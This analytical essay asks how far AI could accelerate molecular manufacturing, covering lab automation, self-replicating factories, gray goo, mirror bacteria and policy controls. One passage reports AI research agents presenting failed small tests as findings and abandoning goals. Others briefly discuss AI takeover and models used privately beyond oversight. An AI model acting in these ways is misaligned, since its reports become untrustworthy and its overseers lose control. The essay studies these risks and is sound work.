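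Knowing a lot about chemistry is also different from being able to do it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, which found that AI systems that answered scientific questions well were not reliably competent in a laboratory. The review adds that a laboratory with very well-connected instruments may still perform only a narrow range of physical tasks.

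### AI at the microscope

Software has also begun to do some of the tedious work that held up Moriarty's group. Wang and colleagues automated the repair of microscope tips in 2021. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that finds molecules in the microscope image and decides how to move them using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. If a molecule seems stuck, the software can plan another path. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the system to assemble a pattern that imitates graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

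Moving molecules around on a surface doesn't join them, but AI has also started to control reactions. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites work from the same year by Zhu and colleagues, in which deep learning drove reactions on a gold surface with control over individual bonds. Each molecule had four bromine atoms, so there were several similar bonds the system could target.

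A microscope tip can change shape without any obvious sign, and the same command may then have a different effect. The title of *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes this sort of problem. Operators know the structure of CBN's molecular tools in advance, which should make it easier for software to take over their work.

Full automation would speed up early experiments much more than late ones. If one attempt took ten minutes, a microscope working day and night could repeat all 351 of CBN's carbon placements in two and a half days. To demonstrate million-step accuracy, the same microscope would need four million successes in a row, which would take at least 76 years. A thousand microscopes could do it in about a month, but someone would have to build and maintain them. Scientists can already run thousands of protein experiments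 on a few plates, which is another reason to expect AI to help more with proteins than with diamond.

### What AI could do in research by late 2026

By 2026, AI companies claimed that their systems were doing a substantial part of AI research. In July, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model does not mention this.

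Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers firmly rejected both of their papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six.

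The reasons are relevant to laboratory work. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial data sets and then treated the failures as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. When Moriarty's group gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, it had to make the sort of decision that the agents handled badly.

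Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had also argued publicly that AI would change the economy slowly. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. The team planned to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

A more impressive but disputed claim came from biology. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21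 hours they narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside one of the enzymes.

The enzyme was already known. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise key features of the system around it, including the repeats and an extra protein. Laboratory tests showed that cells copy the repeats into a series of short RNAs. No one yet knows what the system does, and the work had not been peer-reviewed when Anthropic announced it.

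Even the narrower claim is in dispute. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, as saying that his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". Mestre had shared drafts with Claude through a private account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also covers his claim. He said he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his team's work, and thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the announcement implied. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

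Whoever deserves the credit, the agents searched very fast. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for such an analysis. But Anthropic's scientists have now gone back to slow laboratory work to find out what the system does. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told the same reporters that robots were not close to handling the awkward one-off tasks that a good student does almost without thinking.

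AI can also advise people who do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading language models. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

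The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the uncertainty ranged from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to perform the physical steps.

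This trial is weaker evidence about late 2026 than its publication date suggests. It used models from mid-2025, and it tested whether beginners could use AI, not what an AI could do with robots or expert staff. It does show that good scores on written biology tests had not led to much practical success.

### The arithmetic of the bottleneck

Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of a project's time, and AI makes it s times faster while testing takes as long as before. The project as a whole speeds up by

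1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of testing, f is 80 per cent. Instantaneous thinking would cut the project to two years, making it five times faster. Thinking a thousand times faster would already make the project 4.98 times faster, so thinking a million times faster would add almost nothing. The project can run more than five times faster only if the AI also shortens the testing.

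| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking takes no time | Speed-up if testing also takes a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 20 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 50 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 200 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000 times |

No one knows how much of the work of developing molecular manufacturing is thinking. Moriarty's ten months on diamond went largely on tips and surfaces, which suggests that thinking accounts for well under 80 per cent of that kind of work. The share might be far higher for designing a factory with billions of parts.

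A superhuman AI could shorten the testing too. A better designer needs fewer tests, as the protein results show, and can learn more from each one. Tests can run in parallel. OpenAI says that an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. The AI might also design better instruments, and if it built fast molecular machines, later experiments could be fast too.

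This reply rightly rules out the idea that research must always move at its present speed, but some tests still have to wait for others. Testing time is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round, and adding more tests to each round helps only if later tests don't depend on earlier results. Drexler's route needs one generation of machines to build the next, so nobody can test the second generation until the first one works. Five generations with 20 rounds each would take a little over three months if a round lasted a day, or nearly two years if it lasted a week.

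The computational physicist who guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away was assuming that research would continue at its current pace. If thinking takes 80 per cent of that time, an AI that thought instantly would still need 12 years for testing. To meet Cotra's estimate of a year or two, the AI would have to shorten testing by a factor of six to 12, which seems possible with good robots and many parallel experiments, provided that nanofactories can work at all. Yudkowsky's estimate of a week would require a factor of about 600. Ordering DNA, growing bacteria and purifying the protein usually takes several days, so a week allows perhaps one round of testing, and the first design would have to be almost entirely right.

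## How fast an automated production system could copy itself

Laboratory tests might end with a single working machine. How quickly that machine could multiply into an industry depends on its doubling time. Bacteria have the shortest doubling times measured for any complete living or industrial system.

### From ten minutes to fifteen years

The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in a warm, rich broth, and one salt-marsh species can divide in just under ten. Both need plentiful nutrients to divide this fast. Rich broth contains ready-made amino acids, but when *E. coli* gets only sugar and mineral salts, it has to make them itself and takes about an hour. In the wild, where food is scarce, it usually takes far longer.

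Gubrud's 15 minutes is close to the bacterial figure, probably not by coincidence. *Nanotechnology and International Security* gives no calculation for it, but in *Engines of Creation* Drexler had imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms that could put a million atoms in place every second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, and Drexler pointed out that a bacterium takes about as long. Both the number of atoms and the assembly speed were assumptions. His replicator also floated in a bottle of suitable chemicals, comparable to rich broth for bacteria.

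Drexler's claim that nanofactories could double a stock of capital in under 10,000 seconds has more analysis behind it. *Nanosystems* calculates speeds, energy use and error rates for many of the parts, but nobody has tested a complete set of such parts. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) calls scaling up a huge barrier, because building large things from tiny pieces creates many more points of failure.

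Estimates for robot-run industry start from real data and give much longer doubling times. Binder estimates about a year, a figure repeated in Moorhouse's interview with him for Forethought. Including construction delays lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If owners reinvested half of their output instead of almost all of it, output would double every 20 months. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson puts the doubling time at 15 years for today's economy, about a thousand years for farming societies and a quarter of a million years for foragers.

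| System | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest known bacterium, rich medium | just under 10 minutes | Measured |
| Gubrud's assemblers | 15 minutes | Assumed |
| Drexler's 1986 replicator | 17 minutes | Calculated from an assumed size and speed |
| *E. coli*, rich medium | 20 minutes | Measured |
| *E. coli*, sugar and salts | about 1 hour | Measured |
| Drexler's nanofactories | under 3 hours | Calculated from untested designs |
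| Robot-run industry | 1 to 2 years | Calculated from measured purchases, assuming full automation |
| World economy | 15 years | Estimated from historical data |

A system that copies itself in 20 minutes is about 26,000 times as fast as one that takes a year. Physics allows molecular machinery to copy itself in minutes, since bacteria do it, but bacteria don't show that a machine could copy itself that fast while also following instructions to build something else, or that diamond-like machinery could copy itself at all.

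### What a machine needs to copy itself

In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, describes the simplest version of his machine. A robot carrying a tape of instructions moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second robot. Then it copies its instructions onto the new robot's blank tape and switches the new robot on.

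Von Neumann's robot uses its tape in two ways. It follows the instructions to build the body, and then it copies them without interpreting them. This answers an old objection that a self-copying machine would need a complete description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on without end.

A doubling time means little unless one also knows the system's closure, or how much of itself it can make, because a machine can copy itself quickly if somebody else supplies the parts. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a small tower of four motorised cubes that assembled a second tower in two and a half minutes. That is faster than any bacterium reproduces, but people had made the cubes and kept placing new ones where the robot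 could reach them.

Researchers have gradually raised closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. In *Towards cyclic fabrication systems*, Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) proposed a network of tools and processes that could produce all or most of its own components. They made an electric motor largely from raw materials and a robot arm that could handle the same kind of modules it was built from. RepRap, a British project, developed a 3D printer that could print roughly half the parts for a copy of itself, not counting nuts and bolts, but people still had to assemble the copy.

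Moses and Chirikjian reviewed the field again in 2020. Their review treats robots that copy themselves from raw materials as something engineers have yet to achieve, and discusses the principles such robots would need. Ellery, a Canadian space engineer, also writes that no engineered system has yet replicated itself, and considers physical closure the most important constraint.

In reply to doubts that full closure is possible, Freitas and Merkle argued that American factories, taken together, already make all the kinds of equipment they need. Freitas and Merkle count a system as self-replicating if it produces its own structure, even if people control it. The example would be safer if it covered the whole world, because American factories import many of their chips and minerals. It also shows only that an enormous system, with millions of specialised machines, can have full closure, which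 is very little evidence about whether a hundred tonnes of machinery could.

### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study proposed a system of about that size. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" to the Moon, where it would mine and refine the soil, make parts and grow into a factory able to build more factories. The engineers aimed for one copy a year.

A factory can finish a large job much sooner if it copies itself first. Freitas and Merkle describe a calculation by a NASA working group, which wanted to make a million tons of solar cells from a 100-ton starting load. A factory that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years. If the factory and each of its copies could make one full-size copy a year, there would be 4,096 factories after 12 years, and together they could make the solar cells in another year and a half.

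To achieve closure, the designers had to list every part in the seed, find the ones it couldn't make and add machines to make them. Those machines contain parts too, so the list grows at first. The seed must also make enough of each part. A workshop that can make every type of bearing, but only ten bearings a day, can't finish a copy within a year if the copy needs 5,000.

*Self-replicating systems*, a NASA memorandum by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro from the same year, set out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration. The full lunar factory remains a proposal, and later plans have mostly started with less closure. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) models lunar equipment that cannot copy itself at first but makes more of its own parts over about 20 years. In the model, 12 tonnes landed on the Moon grow to 156 tonnes of equipment. If all 12 tonnes arrived at the start, the average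 doubling time would be about 5.4 years. They arrive over the whole period, so the equipment would have to multiply somewhat faster than that.

*Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*, from Space Settlement Progress, describes another compromise in Ellery's work. Earth would at first send the circuits, motors and sensors as "vitamins", and the lunar machines would make the rest. This is sensible engineering because chips are much lighter than the factory needed to make them, and it also lets the people who send the vitamins decide how fast the system grows.

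### How one bought part limits the whole system

Suppose 100 robots can build another 100 in a year, and the new ones work as well as the old. The robots can make all their own parts except a control chip, and each new robot needs one. The only supplier sells them up to 1,000 chips a year and sells any they don't need to other customers.

| End of year | Robots if they make their own chips | Robots if they can buy 1,000 chips a year |
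|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 7,600 |
| 15 | 3,276,800 | 12,600 |

The two systems grow at the same rate for the first four years. After that, the one that buys its chips adds 1,000 robots a year, no matter how many it already has. Doubling the chip supply would raise its total in year ten to only 13,200. Storing unused chips in the early years would delay this limit on growth slightly.

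The same reasoning works by weight. If a system has closure c and can import a mass I of parts each year, the most it can grow in a year is

I / (1 − c)

At 96 per cent closure, a tonne of imports supports 25 tonnes of growth, and at 99 per cent it supports 100 tonnes. Both would be very useful on the Moon, but until closure reaches 100 per cent, growth can be exponential only if imports also grow exponentially.

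*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the components a humanoid robot needs with the number that the world's suppliers make. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if nobody else buys any reducers.

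That limit is about 30 times the output of 2025, so it doesn't constrain production yet. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand for robots suddenly soared, which would raise the limit. A system that made all its own reducers would next run short of torque sensors and precision encoders, at about 1.25 million robots a year. Each shortage can be solved, but that takes time, and until then the growth of the whole system depends on its slowest supplier.

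### Energy, heat and other limits

A system with full closure would still need energy. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it. If all of that energy went into making more panels, the number of panels would double about every eight months (a year multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2). Doubling would take longer if some of the energy went to anything else, such as the robots, and less time if the panels were better. Fuel-burning power stations generate the energy used to build them sooner, but they need fuel. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at the start of an industrial explosion and two more to double again, because it requires so much equipment.

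Very fast copying runs into the opposite problem, getting rid of heat. In a 2000 paper, Freitas assumed that a replicator living on organic matter would release about 100 megajoules for every kilogram it built. At that rate, a machine that made its own mass in 15 minutes would give off 110 kilowatts per kilogram, about as much as 40 electric kettles. A million tonnes of such machines would give off roughly six times as much power as all of humanity uses. One kilogram could in theory grow to that size in seven and a half hours, but it would need extraordinary cooling long before then. More efficient machines could copy themselves faster. A milder version of the same problem occurs in large tanks of fast-growing bacteria, which need powerful cooling.

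Space also limits growth. If a patch of machinery covers the ground evenly and doubles in area every 15 minutes, its radius must increase by 41 per cent each time. Once the radius reaches 100 kilometres, the edge must advance 41 kilometres in the next quarter of an hour, or about 165 kilometres an hour. By then the machines in the middle have used up the material around them and can help only by sending material outwards. Many small patches would grow faster than one large one, so a replicator that could drift on the wind would be more dangerous than one that crawled.

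Industry depends more on scarce elements than assemblers built mostly of carbon would. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year and has known reserves of almost a billion tonnes. Those would last more than 40 years at today's rate, but if mining doubled every year they would run out in the sixth year. Binder doesn't see this as a serious obstacle, because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so an economy could pay far more for poorer ores, or use aluminium instead. He is probably right that minerals wouldn't stop an industrial explosion early on. But his model leaves out the rising cost of extraction, which could matter later, since ten annual doublings would multiply output a thousandfold.

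Construction time is harder to avoid with ordinary machinery. Denain and Rivière found that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. If each factory took nine months to build another, output couldn't double in less than nine months unless each factory could build several at once.

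Wear slows growth only modestly. If machines would otherwise double every year but 10 per cent of them wore out annually, the doubling time would rise from 12 months to about 14. In an economy growing that fast, half of all machines are less than a year old, so building things to last has little benefit. Moorhouse's interview with Binder discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit such an economy. Wear stops growth only if machines fail before they have replaced themselves, which is a real danger for small machines exposed to radiation or stray molecules.

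### What factories could do by 2026

Some factories, known as "dark factories", already run for long periods with nobody on the production floor. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has for years used robots to make robots near Mount Fuji, reportedly for weeks at a time without supervision. This is the closest thing to machine self-copying in ordinary industry, but it covers only a few of the steps needed to make a robot. Other companies supply the steel and chips, and people, whom announcements of dark factories rarely mention, design the robots, repair the machines and decide what to make next.

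According to the International Federation of Robotics, the world's factories had 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2023. South Korea, the most automated country, had 1,012, so even there employees outnumbered robots by about ten to one. These figures don't measure how much work each robot does, and a welding robot may replace several people, but they still suggest that industry is not close to full automation.

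Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

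These are doubling times for production by people, so they aren't comparable with a bacterium's or a nanofactory's. Humanoid output has doubled quickly, but small numbers are easy to double, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Robotic arms do most of the useful work in factories, and their production has grown slowest.

A country can quickly raise its output of one product without copying its whole industrial economy. After the United States mobilised for the Second World War, its tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year, doubling in less than six months. But it did this partly by converting existing car factories, and growth of that kind stops when there are no more factories to convert. Synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become an industry, even with government money and wartime urgency.

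People still do much of the work in robot factories. Agility Robotics' plant in Oregon plans to have 500 staff and was producing between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, against a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière estimate, based on car and battery plants, that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. That is at least 80 robots per worker each year, so replacing final assembly workers with robots would save much less labour than automating the mines, component makers and builders that the factory relies on.

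Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoids soared at the end of 2027, production of 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of human-level AI. The two estimates disagree less than they seem to, because Denain and Rivière assume human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Denain and Rivière's estimate seems the better guide to the first few years, when nearly all the robots would come from factories that people had built. Binder's becomes more relevant if those robots can then build factories.

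### Drexler's warning about gray goo

The most famous fear about self-copying machines takes up only two paragraphs and a note in Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread on the wind and destroy the biosphere within days. He called this "gray goo" to suggest that something could defeat all other life and still be less interesting than a weed. The machines would not have to be gray or gooey.

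Such a replicator would need much more than a nanofactory does. To have full closure in the wild, it would have to find its own food, break it down, extract energy from it, keep out contaminants and carry a complete set of tools and instructions, all in a body the size of a bacterium. *E. coli* does all this, and if one cell and its descendants kept dividing every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days. This never happens because the food runs out and other organisms eat the bacteria. Drexler worried that artificial replicators might have a much wider diet and no natural enemies.

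Freitas's 2000 paper was the first detailed attempt to calculate how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. Using his figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, he concluded that they would need around 20 months if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be easier to notice.

Converting all living things into machines, a dry mass of about 10¹⁵ kilograms, would release roughly 10²³ joules. Over 20 months, that averages nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, around a hundred times humanity's energy use. Over a single day, it would release heat about ten times as fast as the Earth absorbs it from the Sun. The original scenario, in which the biosphere is gone in days, is therefore very hard to defend for machines that waste anywhere near this much energy.

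Freitas thought that all the cases he examined would allow early detection by people who were watching carefully. Careful monitoring would be needed because exponential growth produces most of the heat near the end. If the replicators doubled every month, then a year before they finished they would be giving off about one four-thousandth of their final heat, too little to show up in global temperatures. Someone would have to look for local hot spots or for the replicators themselves. Even then, 20 months would be enough time to respond only if countermeasures existed.

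In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, that manufacturers would not need free-living replicators. A nanofactory could consist of specialised machines fixed in place, each doing one job and passing parts along. It could make a second nanofactory if someone supplied purified chemicals, power and instructions, but none of its parts could copy itself or survive outside. Such a factory could not escape and consume a forest, or evolve by small mutations as bacteria do.

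This convincingly answers Joy's worry about an accident. Engineers would have to add mobility, foraging and digestion on purpose, and these would make the product worse at its job. It is also consistent with the point about closure, since a factory that needs a special feedstock stops when the supply runs out. The danger of very fast production remains, because a nanofactory without these abilities could still copy itself many times if its owner had plenty of feedstock.

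Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could deliberately build a dangerous replicator, but they thought it would be very difficult and that there would be little reason to try, because ordinary weapons would be easier to make and more attractive to governments. This argument is persuasive for states, but less so for a group that wants indiscriminate destruction or a superhuman AI that doesn't need the biosphere. The main protection against such actors is the difficulty of the engineering, which would probably be reduced by the advances that made nanofactories possible.

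### Mirror-image bacteria

The nearest real concern of this kind comes from biology. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and known life relies on one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating bacteria made entirely of the opposite forms. Some of these scientists had previously worked towards such cells.

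The scientists feared that immune systems would often fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably be unable to attack them either. The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. Participants at later meetings, including one in Paris in 2025, widely agreed that the cells should not be made, but agreed much less about how far to restrict research leading towards them.

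Mirror bacteria could digest only part of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, so they might grow slowly or fail to establish themselves. But they are a more credible threat than gray goo because nobody would have to invent a new kind of replicator. Ordinary bacteria already have full closure, and a mirror version should in principle work the same way.

A replicator needn't be fast to be dangerous. Freitas calculated that machines copying themselves very quickly would give off enough heat to be detected. But a bacterium that divided once a day and had few natural enemies could spread for a long time without noticeably warming its surroundings.

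## Which technology should come first, and what could be controlled

Scientists warned against mirror bacteria about a decade before anyone was likely to make them. Umbrello and Baum discuss the advantage of such early warnings in their study of molecular manufacturing. While a field is young, few laboratories, companies and careers depend on it, so governments can restrict it fairly easily. But nobody yet knows the details well enough to say what the restrictions should be, and by the time they do, the field may be too big to stop. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

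Molecular manufacturing is still at the early stage, while AI is well past it. Several writers have tried to get around the dilemma by asking which technology would be safer to have first. Changing the order might be possible even if stopping either technology isn't, because a government or rich donor can speed up one field without anyone else's permission.

### Three arguments about order

Gubrud preferred assemblers to come early, when people would still do most of the engineering. He wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that the world might then have "a better chance to digest the prospect of a self-replicating capital base". If assemblers came late, when advanced AI could already design products and run factories, he thought the move from breakthrough to full deployment would probably be too fast to control.

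Bostrom argued that superhuman AI should come before molecular manufacturing. A safe AI could help people manage molecular manufacturing, but molecular manufacturing would do little to make an AI safe. If molecular manufacturing came first, people would have to survive it without an AI's help and then face the dangers of AI as well.

Bostrom also distinguished dangers that last as long as a situation does from dangers that people pass through once. Living beside hostile neighbours armed with assemblers would be the first kind. At a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk would reach about 10 per cent over ten years and 40 per cent over fifty. Bostrom thought the danger from superhuman AI came mostly from the transition itself, so waiting longer would not add to it and would leave more time to prepare. He therefore had a reason to want AI to come before molecular manufacturing,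 but not to want it soon.

Yudkowsky worried that molecular computers could let somebody build an AI by brute force, as happens in his story of the well-meaning consortium, without making it any easier to give that AI safe aims. He was also sceptical of the plan to develop defences against molecular weapons first, because he thought an attack usually takes less sophistication than a defence.

A simple calculation shows where the three disagree. Let a be the chance of getting safely through the arrival of superhuman AI if it comes first, and m the chance of then getting safely through molecular manufacturing. Let n be the chance of getting through molecular manufacturing if that comes first, and b the chance of then getting through AI. The chance of surviving both is

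AI first: a × m

molecular manufacturing first: n × b

Suppose, using invented figures, that we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving the arrival of AI and a 90 per cent chance of surviving molecular manufacturing, whichever comes first. The chance of surviving both is then 72 per cent in either order. Each argument for developing one technology first amounts to changing one of these numbers. Yudkowsky would put the chance of surviving AI far lower.

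| Assumption | Number changed | AI first | Molecular manufacturing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order makes no difference | none | 72% | 72% |
| Safe AI manages later dangers (Bostrom) | m rises to 99% | 79% | 72% |
| Molecular computers make unsafe AI easier to build (Yudkowsky) | b falls to 50% | 72% | 45% |
| AI makes deployment too fast to control (Gubrud) | m falls to 60% | 48% | 72% |

Bostrom and Gubrud disagree about the number m because they imagine different AIs. Bostrom imagines one that is safe and capable enough to protect people in general, while Gubrud imagines hostile states each using their own AI to arm faster. If rivals each have AI, its arrival before molecular manufacturing may make molecular manufacturing more dangerous, even if every AI does what its owner wants. Who controls the AI therefore matters at least as much as which technology comes first.

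### The order we have

AI is far ahead of molecular manufacturing. By 2026 AI was doing a substantial amount of engineering work, while the best mechanosynthesis had produced a chain of four carbon atoms. The order Gubrud hoped for is no longer realistic, because AI would have to stop advancing for decades while molecular manufacturing caught up. The present situation is close to the one he feared, except that laboratory tests would probably still slow the last steps.

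Bostrom's argument for developing AI first is about a safe superhuman AI, but the AI that arrives before nanotechnology may be neither safe nor superhuman. If it could shorten the development of assemblers by decades but couldn't defend anyone against them, it would bring the danger forward without the protection. Rival companies and governments are also developing AI at the same time, which looks more like Gubrud's assumption than Bostrom's.

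Progress on ordinary chips has weakened Yudkowsky's warning, but molecular computers still matter because governments can limit who gets the most advanced chips, which come from a few very large plants. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. That week the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power.

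This kind of control would disappear if nanofactories could make better chips anywhere, and it may weaken even without them. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

### Whether to prepare now

In 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, guessed there was a 1–2 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His term "advanced nanotechnology" is slightly broader than molecular manufacturing, since it includes any nanoscale machinery with similar abilities.

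He worked out the chance of AI coming first and nanotechnology following by 2040 separately:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (it follows in time) ≈ 3%

Adding the two gives his overall guess of 4–5 per cent. Snodin stressed that all these numbers were unstable, and his estimate of the chance that the technology is possible at all ranged from 20 to 70 per cent. But the calculation is useful because it shows which estimates to update. Many forecasters would now give transformative AI by 2040 a much higher chance than 16 per cent. Using 50 per cent and leaving the other estimates unchanged would raise the 3 per cent to 10. Most of the probability would then come from futures in which AI develops the technology.

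The CBN experiments are the other big change. Snodin did not think scanning probes were the most promising route, but he thought surprisingly quick progress with them was perhaps the most likely way for the technology to turn out easier than it seemed. The results justify somewhat more confidence that mechanosynthesis can work. They are a much weaker reason to expect a nanofactory soon, since the equipment can't make any of its own parts.

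Snodin also expected many years of obvious warning, because companies and universities would be working openly or, at least, relevant academics would suddenly go quiet. That still seems likely for a whole industry. But CBN's staff had worked on the problem for years before the December 2025 paper, and few people outside a small circle were paying attention, so warning signs could be missed.

In its profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours doubts that present work would still matter if automated research develops the technology. Such research would itself change the world and might make today's plans irrelevant. The profile also notes that early work could do harm by attracting interest to a dangerous technology. Still, it recommends that at least two or three people work on the subject full time. Snodin estimated that about one person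 did in 2022.

The doubt is reasonable for technical plans, since someone who spends five years deciding which molecular tools to regulate may find that an AI has invented different ones. It is much less convincing for treaties and inspections, which depend less on the details and take a long time to set up. Formal negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, and the treaty took effect in 1997. If AI could develop molecular manufacturing in a year or two, as Cotra expects, any inspection system would have to exist beforehand, which is a reason to start on these institutions early.

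### Where controls could act

Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. Some work if one capable group adopts them, some need a majority, and some fail if a single person refuses. A ban on self-copying weapons is in the last category if one weapon can multiply into an arsenal. An inspection system for ordinary robot factories could still work if a few people refused, because the factories are large and grow slowly enough for others to respond.

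| Control | What outsiders can observe | Who could evade it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI development | Chip sales, large data centres, tests of models | Developers using a model privately; states with their own chips | Voluntary audits, some early government access, US export rules |
| Screening of biological orders | DNA sequences and customers' names | Owners of DNA synthesisers; anyone whose design matches no known danger | Common among large suppliers, mostly voluntary |
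| Restrictions built into machines | Designs and records, if owners share them | The machine's maker, or an owner who can remove the lock | Voluntary guidelines for machines that don't exist |
| Inspection of large facilities | Buildings, power use, heat, deliveries | States that refuse entry; small or very fast producers | In place for nuclear and chemical plants, not for automated industry |
| Limits on space weapons | Launches and most orbits | States whose satellites have both peaceful and military uses | Nuclear weapons banned from orbit, ordinary weapons allowed |

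### Limits on AI

Limits on AI act earliest, and would help against both an arms race and an AI takeover. A US executive order of June 2026 is a modest example. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, explains that the government gets up to 30 days with certain advanced models before their developers release them to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. A month of testing might reveal that a model could plan a cyber attack. But the review is tied to release, and a company could use its own model to design robots or molecular tools without releasing it to anyone.

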